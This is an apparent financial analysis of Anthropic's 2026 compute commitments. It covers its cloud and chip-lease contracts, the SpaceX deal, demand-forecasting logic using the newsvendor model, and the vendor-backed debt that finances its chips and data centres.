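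The Broadcom leases give a better one. In April 2026 Broadcom agreed to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips to Anthropic from 2027, according to InterCapital. Assume that the $161.2 billion of five-year leases covers exactly this capacity. Then the chips cost

$161.2 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 3.5 gigawatts ≈ $9.2 billion per gigawatt a year.

Adding the cost of a building, power and operations would bring the total into Amodei's range. If the leases cover more capacity than this, the true price is lower.

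Announcements that give both gigawatts and dollars can be misleading, because the dollars may not cover all the gigawatts. In April 2026, Amazon offered Anthropic up to five gigawatts, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years. At Amodei's figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost $500–750 billion over that period. The minimum in the S-1, $110.0 billion, would pay for only about one. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's, but hardly by a factor of five. It is more likely that five gigawatts is the most Anthropic can use, and that it has to pay only the $110.0 billion minimum.

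### Anthropic's obligations by date and supplier

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in obligations by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, as EconoTimes reported. If the 2030 figure includes the $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027, the annual bill rises steeply after that:

($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year.

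The remaining $449.3 billion averages about $30 billion a year over 15 years. The drop after 2030 probably reflects five-year chip leases ending while contracts for buildings and power continue. Anthropic will presumably sign new contracts long before then, so the drop doesn't mean its spending is expected to fall.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace. The bill for the first of the next four years is slightly larger than that, and the later bills are larger still.

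The main contracts differ in what their headline figures mean:

| Supplier or programme | Amount | Period | Main ways out or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | serious breach by Google |
| Amazon, cloud | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft, cloud | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | serious breach by Microsoft, or undelivered tranches |
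| SpaceX, cloud | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom, equipment leases | $161.2 billion | five-year leases | – |
| Anthropic Direct, leases | $125.2 billion | five-year leases | – |
| Google and others, more TPUs | estimated $125–150 billion | delivery 2028 to 2031 | depends on delivery, use and price |

The rows cannot be added into a meaningful total because some are minimums, one is a maximum, one is an estimate, and the Broadcom and Anthropic Direct leases may overlap. The three cloud minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31% of all the obligations.

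In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic separated its firm commitments from less certain ones, writing that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total came from arrangements that could be terminated or that depended on conditions. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot lease the facility it needs. Nscale, another cloud company, only has to make its "best efforts" to find financing. AMD's contract depends on agreement about price, financing and capacity.

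Subtracting the $213.8 billion leaves about $681.6 billion that Anthropic treats as firm. A larger share of the near-term amount is firm, since only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion then due within a year was conditional or open to termination.

Anthropic could be out of both its SpaceX contracts by the end of May 2027. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the four months from June to September 2027 would cost $12.4 billion, far more than the $4.3 billion that Anthropic put in the uncertain group for that year. Anthropic must therefore have counted most of those payments as firm or left them out of the total. If it counted them as firm, the $681.6 billion includes a large sum it could still avoid.

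An outside tally gives a smaller firm amount. The market newsletter AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases total $437.4 billion, so they could account for nearly all of the non-cancellable amount. AIStockWire counts only contracts it can list individually, $671.5 billion in all, so it misses more than $200 billion of the obligations in the S-1. The firm amount is probably between $441.7 billion and the earlier, larger figure.

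### Why the published totals differ

Within seven weeks, news outlets and analysts published totals that ranged from $518 billion to $900.9 billion:

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | at least $518 billion | planned AI infrastructure spending over the next decade, as Reuters saw it in Anthropic's filing documents |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed deals plus the TPU estimate of $125–150 billion |
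| 26 October | up to $750 billion | at least $475 billion of cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | purchase commitments and leases signed before and after 30 September |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | the same kinds of obligation, updated |
| 14 November | $671.5 billion | AIStockWire's list of individual contracts, including "up to" amounts |

Part of the difference is real growth. Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. After June, new and amended agreements added about $245 billion. These three categories overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice.

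The rest of the difference comes from what each writer included. Anthropic left the total blank in the version of 26 October, so journalists calculated their own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added the estimate for future TPUs, which Anthropic had kept out of its table of commitments. It also dated the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which must be a mistake, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion at that time.

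The $750 billion figure comes from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn wrote that Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. But that sum adds the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX to the three cloud minimums as they then stood, $269.4 billion, so it is neither the least nor the most that Anthropic will pay.

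For most purposes $900.9 billion is the best total, because it is the table's latest figure from Anthropic itself. It may not include everything Anthropic has agreed to buy. If it excludes the TPU estimate, as Anthropic's earlier table did, the full amount is above $1 trillion.

Early public figures were a poor guide to the final contracts. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft grew from $30 billion at announcement to at least $44.9 billion. An earlier press report put its Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, while the S-1 first gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over a little more than seven. Zinner cautions that the two Google figures may not cover the same agreements.

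### SpaceX: a large contract with a short exit

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two SpaceX data centres full of Nvidia chips. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate in the first two months while the capacity came into service. SpaceX had spare capacity. It had run into delays sending data between Colossus 1 and its other sites, and had problems with mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

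The full 34 months at the normal rate would cost $42.5 billion, but either company could cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Musk wrote on X that this amounted to a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) calculates that either company could have left by early November 2026. SpaceX cited the ability to exit quickly as its reason for not filing the contracts with the US securities regulator.

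The deal's ceiling then rose to $84.5 billion by late September and to $120.5 billion, under two agreements, by October. Anthropic expects all the capacity to be available in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month. The companies kept the 90-day clause but moved the first dates for giving notice to January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May.

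This makes it possible to estimate what Anthropic cannot avoid. Six months at the full rate, from December to May, cost

6 × $3.1 billion = $18.6 billion.

The actual amount for those months is smaller because one agreement can end in April, though Anthropic also has to pay for the capacity it uses in October and November. Anthropic therefore cannot avoid paying roughly $20 billion, about a sixth of the headline figure.

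The short exit protects Anthropic if demand is too low, but SpaceX can use it too. If SpaceX fixed its technical problems and wanted the chips for its own Grok models, or found a tenant willing to pay more, Anthropic would have three months to replace a very large amount of capacity. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this could happen before much of Anthropic's planned capacity exists, since nearly all the spending on its conditional contracts falls after September 2027. Google, Amazon and others will deliver some capacity before then.

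Anthropic probably sees SpaceX as a stopgap. It has told investors that it intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX contracts to be the first Anthropic gives up.

### Anthropic Direct: leased chips in dedicated data centres

Anthropic uses its Anthropic Direct programme to get computing capacity without buying a cloud service. Partners find the land, power and buildings and operate the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Anthropic names Fluidstack, a data centre developer, as one of the partners. The first site opened in 2026. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year.

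The programme separates two decisions that a cloud contract combines. Anthropic commits to the building and its power first, because they take longest to arrange, and orders the chips later, when it knows better how much compute it needs. If demand falls short in the meantime, Anthropic is left with an expensive empty building but avoids the larger cost of filling it. Waiting also lets it choose a newer chip.

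Once Anthropic signs the chip lease, it loses most of this flexibility. The $125.2 billion is rent, which a tenant normally owes until the lease ends. The SpaceX contract costs more per year at full delivery, about $37 billion, but Anthropic can stop paying within months. Anthropic accepts a longer obligation under Anthropic Direct because it expects "long-term economic advantages" and less dependence on cloud companies that also compete with it.

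Anthropic also takes on problems that a cloud company would otherwise handle. Chips could arrive before the building has power, or the building could be ready while the chips are late. Anthropic warned investors in November that some of its partners rely on outside lenders or guarantors, and that capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if that support disappeared. A contract can excuse Anthropic from paying for machines that never arrive, but Anthropic still has to find others for its customers.

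### Running Claude on four kinds of chip

A developer that can use only Nvidia's chips has to accept Nvidia's prices and delivery dates. Anthropic manages its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips as a "single, fungible pool", meaning one chip can stand in for another. Software it calls an orchestration layer assigns each job to chips in the pool.

Being able to use different companies' chips helps Anthropic most before it signs a contract. If Google asks too much for its next block of TPUs, Anthropic can credibly threaten to order from Amazon or AMD instead. It can also buy whatever is available soonest, which is how it could use SpaceX's spare Nvidia chips. For Anthropic Direct, it can lease a building before choosing which company's chips to install.

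The advantage of using several chip types is much smaller after signing. If Anthropic moves work from Google to Amazon, it still owes Google the minimum of $121.3 billion. The work runs on a more suitable chip, but the total bill may not fall. Anthropic also still depends on rivals, because Google and Amazon design two of the four chip types and develop competing AI models. Anthropic has warned that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders.

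The software also costs money, because each kind of chip needs its own low-level code, which engineers have to tune again when the models or the chips change. Anthropic describes the orchestration layer as the result of "years of significant investment", without giving an amount. Brown describes dozens of engineers working for months on each new chip type. Forty engineers working for six months, at an assumed $1 million a year each, would cost roughly $20 million. A 1% discount on the Amazon minimum would save $1.1 billion. Even if upkeep makes the real cost of the software many times higher, a small improvement in the terms of one large contract could cover it.

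## How much compute to order when demand is uncertain

Anthropic owes most of the money in its contracts whether or not customers want Claude, so a wrong forecast of demand is expensive. Krishna Rao, its finance chief, warned against buying too little compute in *Krishna Rao* (2026), a May 2026 episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best. In Sozai's transcript of the interview, he also says that a company that buys too much goes out of business. He spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute.

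Amodei estimates that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a company has to order compute for customers it doesn't have yet. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that in December 2025 he called this a "real dilemma", because nobody knows how quickly the economic value of AI will grow in the meantime.

### The cone of uncertainty

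Rao uses the phrase "cone of uncertainty" for the range of revenues that Anthropic might have one or two years ahead. The range widens with time because growth compounds, so a small difference in the monthly rate becomes a very large difference in sales. Suppose a company starts with revenue of $10 billion a year, about where Anthropic stood at the beginning of 2026:

| Growth per year | Growth per month | Yearly revenue after two years |
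|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.6% | $90 billion |
| 5-fold | 14.4% | $250 billion |
| 10-fold | 21.2% | $1,000 billion |

Monthly growth differs by seven percentage points between the second and third rows, and after two years revenue in the faster-growing row is four times that in the other. After a few good or bad months, a company could easily misjudge which row it is in.

Rao therefore plans with several scenarios instead of a single forecast. Anthropic picks several points in the cone of possible outcomes, estimates the compute each would require, and works backwards to what it should order now. It aims towards the top end of the range. Rao also revises his assumptions whenever the evidence changes, because a forecast updated only at quarterly board meetings would be out of date.

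### Ordering a trillion dollars of compute

In his interview with Patel, published on 13 February 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic would not order enough compute for the best case. Its revenue had grown tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match, but contracts run for about five years, so it would be committing to $5 trillion. Amodei said that if revenue then came to $800 billion, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy.

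In the $800 billion case, a company still growing tenfold a year would reach $1 trillion in revenue in about five weeks, and lenders might well cover the gap until then. If growth stopped at $800 billion, the shortfall would be fatal, because Amodei set the compute order equal to all of the forecast revenue and left no margin for error.

His other two cases are more convincing. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, and the company would be short by $750 billion a year. If tenfold growth resumed after a year's pause, revenue would be $100 billion and the gap would be $900 billion, which no lender could cover.

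Amodei concluded that Anthropic should buy enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and accept some risk of having too little or too much. That was modest compared with the plans of the largest technology companies. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, noted that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent, up to $185 billion. Both have large older businesses that would help pay for a mistake.

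Amodei thought Anthropic could bear the remaining risk because its margins give it a buffer and it sells mainly to businesses, whose spending he considers steadier than consumers'. Kahn's reporting weakens the second reason. He reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun to offer discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than three months' revenue.

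### Why not buy far more?

Patel thought this caution was inconsistent with Amodei's own forecasts. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large number of AI systems that each match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's intellect. He gives this a 90% chance of happening within ten years, and his hunch is that it will take one to three. Patel estimated that the world pays people roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, and he argued that anyone who really expected such systems so soon should want as much compute as money can buy.

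Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less confident about when it would bring in money. After the geniuses exist, trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to arrive, or conceivably five, because new technology has to spread through the economy, which economists call diffusion. He gave the example of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. A developer can install it in minutes, but a large company has to get approval from its lawyers, check security, explain the cost to its managers and plan how thousands of developers will start using it. Start-ups adopt it many months earlier. Medicine is slower still. Even after researchers had a Covid vaccine, it took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

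Patel called diffusion an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. Companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes months to learn the work and may turn out to be a bad choice. An AI system could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company could copy one it already trusted. He also suggested that a developer with a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for slow customers. If a bank or a drug company didn't want the geniuses, they could start their own companies or do AI research.

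That last point is a good one, and Amodei did not fully answer it. He replied that clinical trials would still take time and that research has diminishing returns. But the geniuses' own companies would also need time to find customers, and a developer has to pay its suppliers in cash every month. If it orders $1 trillion a year of compute from mid-2027 and the geniuses arrive in mid-2028, it will owe $1 trillion before they have earned anything. So Amodei can expect enormous demand and still be right to refuse a fixed order of that size if he can't say which year the demand will come.

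Uncertain timing is a stronger reason to avoid fixed obligations than to avoid preparing to expand. A developer that expects the geniuses soon could secure land and electricity now and order the chips later, which is roughly how Anthropic Direct works.

The supply of compute is also physically limited. Amodei said that nobody could provide $10 trillion of compute in mid-2027 at any price. He estimated that the whole industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that annual additions were tripling each year, which would bring them to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a gigawatt, that is $3–4.5 trillion a year. On these estimates, the industry is on course to build roughly what Patel recommended. Patel still felt that Anthropic's purchases suited someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei denied thinking this, and said he found it hard to see how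 the industry would not earn trillions before 2030.

### A simple model of profit

The imaginary company that Amodei described to Patel also shows how forecasts affect profit. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for research, including training new models. If each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in $3 of revenue, the company takes in $150 billion and makes a $50 billion profit after paying for all its compute.

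The company chooses the $100 billion in advance, but demand decides how it gets used. If customers need less than $50 billion of compute, researchers get the rest. If they need more, research has to shrink. The profit is

3 × (compute that customers use) − $100 billion.

Amodei gave figures only for the case where the forecast is right. The other two rows follow from the same assumptions:

| Compute customers use | Revenue | Profit | Left for research |
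|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion | $70 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion | $30 billion |

The company breaks even when customers use about $33 billion of compute. Every $1 billion of error in the forecast moves profit by $3 billion, because revenue changes while the compute bill stays fixed. Amodei concluded that a higher profit than planned means an AI company underestimated demand, and a loss means it overestimated.

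A very profitable year may also be bad for the next model. With $30 billion for research instead of $50 billion, the company has 40% less compute to develop it, which lowers the model's score by about 2.2 points on the invented scale used earlier, where a tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. With $70 billion, the score rises by about 1.5 points, so the company that misjudged demand and lost $10 billion would have a better product to sell the following year.

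When Patel asked whether Anthropic expected profits because it was systematically buying too little, Amodei said no. A company that predicted demand exactly would make a profit every year, since the margin on serving customers is large enough to pay for the research. This depends on prices not falling. If several developers had spare chips at once, they would probably cut prices to get them used, and a dollar of compute might support $2 of revenue instead of $3, in which case the middle row of the table would show no profit.

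Amodei also left out salaries and all other costs, but his figures were not especially optimistic by Anthropic's recent standards. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $11.6 billion. That is about $2.07 for each dollar of compute, compared with $1.50 in the middle row.

### Dividing the compute that has arrived

Rao described three uses for Anthropic's compute: developing models, helping its own staff and serving customers. Each team says what it would do with more, and they discuss which use would bring the best return. Because most jobs can run on any of its chips, Anthropic can change the division at short notice. But it will not cut compute for model development below a certain amount, even if that makes it harder to serve customers, according to Sozai's transcript.

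Suppose the company reserves at least $40 billion for research. This floor changes the bottom row of the table, where customers want $70 billion of compute, because the company can now give them only $60 billion. Revenue is $180 billion and profit is $80 billion, so the floor lowers profit by $30 billion that year. The next model gets a third more compute than it otherwise would, worth about 1.2 points. The company is betting that a better model will win back at least the $30 billion in later sales.

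Anthropic has not published its floor, but it evidently kept much of its compute for uses other than serving customers during the shortages of 2026. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of the year at $2.4 billion. Even if all of that fell in the second quarter, it would be only 43% of the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on compute that quarter.

An interviewer asked Rao how quickly Anthropic could use two or even ten times its current compute if it suddenly became available. Rao thought Anthropic could put it to work very quickly across all three uses, although the mix of chips would have made this hard a year or two earlier. This makes ordering slightly too much less dangerous in practice, though Anthropic would still have to find the money for the extra compute.

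### The newsvendor rule

Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run a business, has a standard method for this kind of problem, called the newsvendor model. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, but if the seller runs out, they lose the profit they would have made from each customer they turn away.

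Let Cu be the cost of ordering one unit too few, and Co the cost of ordering one unit too many. The seller should keep adding units for as long as the next one is expected to bring in more than it loses. It saves Cu if demand turns out to be high enough to use it, and wastes Co if not. The two balance when

chance that demand falls below the order = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

Amodei's invented numbers illustrate the rule. A dollar of compute supports $3 of revenue, so a company that is one dollar short loses $2 of profit, and Cu is 2. A dollar of unused compute is lost, so Co is 1. The ratio is 2 ÷ 3. The company should order enough to have a two-thirds chance of ending up with spare capacity, because a shortage costs it twice as much as a surplus of the same size.

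For example, suppose customers might need anywhere from $20 billion to $80 billion of compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. The company should order $60 billion for them, $10 billion more than their average need.

The best order is smaller if the company can cover a shortage by renting at short notice. If short-term capacity costs 1.5 times the contract price, the company pays $1.50 for each dollar of capacity it is short but still makes the sale, so it loses only 50 cents. Cu falls to 0.5 and the ratio to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. The best order drops from $60 billion to $40 billion, and the company should expect to rent extra capacity two times out of three.

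This works only if short-term capacity is available. When every developer is short of compute at once, there may be little to rent at any price, and Cu moves back towards 2. Whether Anthropic should order aggressively therefore depends a good deal on how many spare chips other companies will have in a year or two, which is about as hard to predict as Anthropic's own sales.

### How the risk of bankruptcy lowers the order

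Under the newsvendor rule, which maximizes average profit, a loss of $50 billion is only fifty times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. That works for a newsvendor, who can absorb a bad day's losses, but a large enough loss would also end all of an AI company's future profits.

Suppose the company in the example can't rent extra capacity and has ordered $50 billion, the middle of the range. Another $1 billion of compute has an even chance of earning $2 billion or losing $1 billion, so it adds $0.5 billion to average profit. Now suppose the owners' stake is worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, and they would lose all of it in a bankruptcy. If the extra order raised the chance of bankruptcy by just 0.05 percentage points, the expected loss would be about $0.5 billion, cancelling the gain. A company in this position should order well under $60 billion.

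Other considerations favor a larger order. Spare chips can be used for research, so unlike unsold newspapers, they keep some value. If research makes them worth half their cost, Co falls to 0.5 and the ratio rises to 80%. In a growing business, this year's surplus may also be needed next year. A customer who can't get enough of Claude may switch to a rival for good, so a shortage can cost more than one lost sale.

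None of these effects has a reliable public estimate, so the rule can't determine how much compute Anthropic should order. But it does explain how Amodei's and Rao's positions can be consistent. Rao aims towards the top of the cone because shortages are expensive, and Amodei refuses to order for the very top because a surplus of that size could destroy the company.

### What happened in 2026

Demand soon exceeded Anthropic's plans. At the company's developer conference in May, Amodei said that it had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that he found this growth "too hard to handle", and VentureBeat quoted him blaming it for the company's "difficulties with compute".

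Eighty-fold annualized growth means that sales roughly tripled in three months, since tripling every quarter for a year multiplies them by 81. Rao gives similar figures, with annualized revenue rising from about $9 billion at the start of the year to more than $30 billion at the end of March.

A developer that runs short of compute has to ration it, whether by limiting how much each subscriber can use in a given period, slowing down its answers, or turning away new customers. In March the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic needed well over five gigawatts by the end of the year and would struggle to get there. He blamed Amodei's caution, which he thought had left Anthropic in a worse position than OpenAI.

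Anthropic responded by looking for capacity it could use immediately. Rao said it would take near-term compute wherever it could find it, after checking the price, contract length, location, chip type and how efficiently Claude would run on it. The largest resulting deal was the SpaceX contract, which he expected to help most with consumers and individual professionals. This suggests the shortage had affected those customers badly.

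In the second quarter, Anthropic's results resembled the bottom row of Amodei's table. It had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Actual revenue was about $0.7 billion higher and operating profit about $0.4 billion higher. Over half of the extra revenue became profit, as expected when a company has already paid for most of its compute.

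The third quarter was different, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported. The first-quarter revenue and result in this table come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals that Rijo gives:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth if the pace lasted a year | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 80-fold, by Amodei's account | −$1.7 billion |
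| Second | $11.6 billion | 36-fold | $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 4.6-fold | −$567 million |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that it said costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

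The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much of it was the premium. If the price was 1.5 times the contract rate, as in the newsvendor example, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract. Anthropic would have saved $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. Even a premium of 13% would account for the entire loss. But the donation charges would also account for it, since Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion without them. The short-term compute was expensive, but it is misleading to blame it alone for the loss.

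This kind of loss does not appear in Amodei's table, where companies lose money only by ordering too much. Anthropic had ordered too little and then paid a premium to catch up. Paying the premium may still have been the best choice available by the summer. At a premium of 50%, a dollar's worth of capacity costs $1.50 and supports $3 of revenue on Amodei's numbers, which is much better than turning the customer away.

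Growth slowed just as the extra capacity arrived, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Besides the slip in the relative quality of Anthropic's models, Mowshowitz points to OpenAI's impressive Astra model and mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

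Amodei and Patel had mostly debated how fast the whole economy would adopt AI. The third quarter showed that demand for one developer's models is also uncertain, since it can weaken while demand for AI keeps rising. A forecast of the "country of geniuses" does little to help predict such a shift.

The year's results can't show whether Anthropic's original orders were too low, because a sensible plan will sometimes leave a company short, and few planners would have allowed for sales tripling in a quarter. Still, revenue ran well ahead of the plan even after growth slowed. Tenfold growth from $10 billion would have brought annualized revenue to about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter, but it reached $67.8 billion. Anthropic's caution cost it a premium on short-term compute, perhaps one or two billion dollars in that quarter, and an unknown amount in lost sales.

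Anthropic has since ordered much more, which has increased the risk of a surplus. Its compute bill will average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Revenue has to reach 1.7 times its third-quarter pace to cover that bill, before salaries and other costs. This would take less than five months at the third quarter's rate of growth, but three years at 20% a year. If revenue did not grow, Anthropic would be short by about $49 billion a year. Its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover that gap for about three years.

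## How suppliers, lenders and shareholders finance the computers

Share sales pay for only a small part of Anthropic's computing. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the November public offering at about $81 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders selling their shares. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy another $26.0 billion of shares at the offering price, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Together, the two sums equal about 12% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in obligations.

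In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was then below $9 billion, and its latest funding round had valued it at $183 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the plan as a case study. Selling $50 billion of new shares at that valuation would have given the buyers about 21% of the company, greatly reducing the existing owners' share. If Anthropic had waited and sold the shares at its May 2026 valuation, the buyers would have received only about 5%, but it would have ordered its chips six months later.

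Anthropic's partners borrowed most of the money instead. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings. The lenders were banks, insurers and private-credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. These lenders want predictable payments, which a long lease provides.

### Borrowing against future rent

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 5.75% interest, buys chips and rents them out for five years. To repay the loan in equal yearly payments, it needs

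$10 billion ÷ 4.24 ≈ $2.36 billion a year.

The factor of 4.24 is the number of dollars lenders would pay today for a promise of $1 a year for five years, if they want a return of 5.75%. A tenant's lease for $2.36 billion a year can therefore finance the immediate purchase of $10 billion of chips. If lenders trusted the tenant less and wanted 8.5%, the factor would fall to 3.94 and the same lease would raise only $9.3 billion.

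Lenders had reason to be wary of Anthropic because its very rapid growth gave them little evidence of how it would cope with new technology, stronger rivals or new regulation. Broadcom and Google had longer records and more varied income, and both gain when developers use more of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps design. They provided a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying rent. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing because suppliers use their credit to support purchases of their own products, while other investors provide most of the cash.

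### The $34.5 billion chip deal

The larger of the two borrowings pays for more than one gigawatt of Google TPU systems. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. They lend to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company set up for this one transaction). It buys the racks (cabinets of linked chips) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.

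This debt belongs to the vehicle. Anthropic owes the rent, so adding the $34.5 billion to Anthropic's lease obligations would count much of the same money twice.

The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion expected by summer 2027. The amount they have at risk thus stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize. They also divided the debt into three tranches, which differ in interest and protection:

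| Tranche | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If the vehicle suffers losses, it has to repay A1 and A2 before B. B investors accept this in return for 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 investors receive. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year when the debt is at its peak. Not all of this saving can be credited to Broadcom, because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support.

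If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom then covers any shortfall. In its quarterly report, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion and referred to Anthropic only as "a customer". Its exposure rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent.

The table below shows how the losses would be divided if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. The balance should never get that high, because Anthropic will have started repaying before the last racks arrive.

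| Money from selling the racks | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The A investors depend mostly on Broadcom. Only the B investors, who supplied 13% of the money, depend on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips.

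Broadcom can probably afford this one guarantee. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in early May 2026, so the maximum loss equals about eight months of operating cash flow at that rate. Broadcom also profits from the sales. Its chip business as a whole earned 62 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue that quarter, although complete AI racks may earn less.

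A second chip deal, nearly twice as large, followed in October. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion for another special purpose vehicle, which will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The three banks arranged the "first lien" debt, which has the first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone committed to the second lien, which ranks behind it. Broadcom again supported an amount equal to the first-lien debt, this time by guaranteeing part of the equipment's later value.

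### The data centres and Google's support

The chips also need buildings. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct them, and Anthropic's partner Fluidstack will rent the finished space for Anthropic's use. In the table, capacity means the power available to the computers themselves:

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
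| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

Using several developers gets capacity built faster because each already controls scarce resources such as permits and a large grid connection. The two financing structures that look newest carry much more debt per megawatt than the other three. Either these sites cost more to build, or their owners put in less of their own money, which would leave lenders with less protection against losses.

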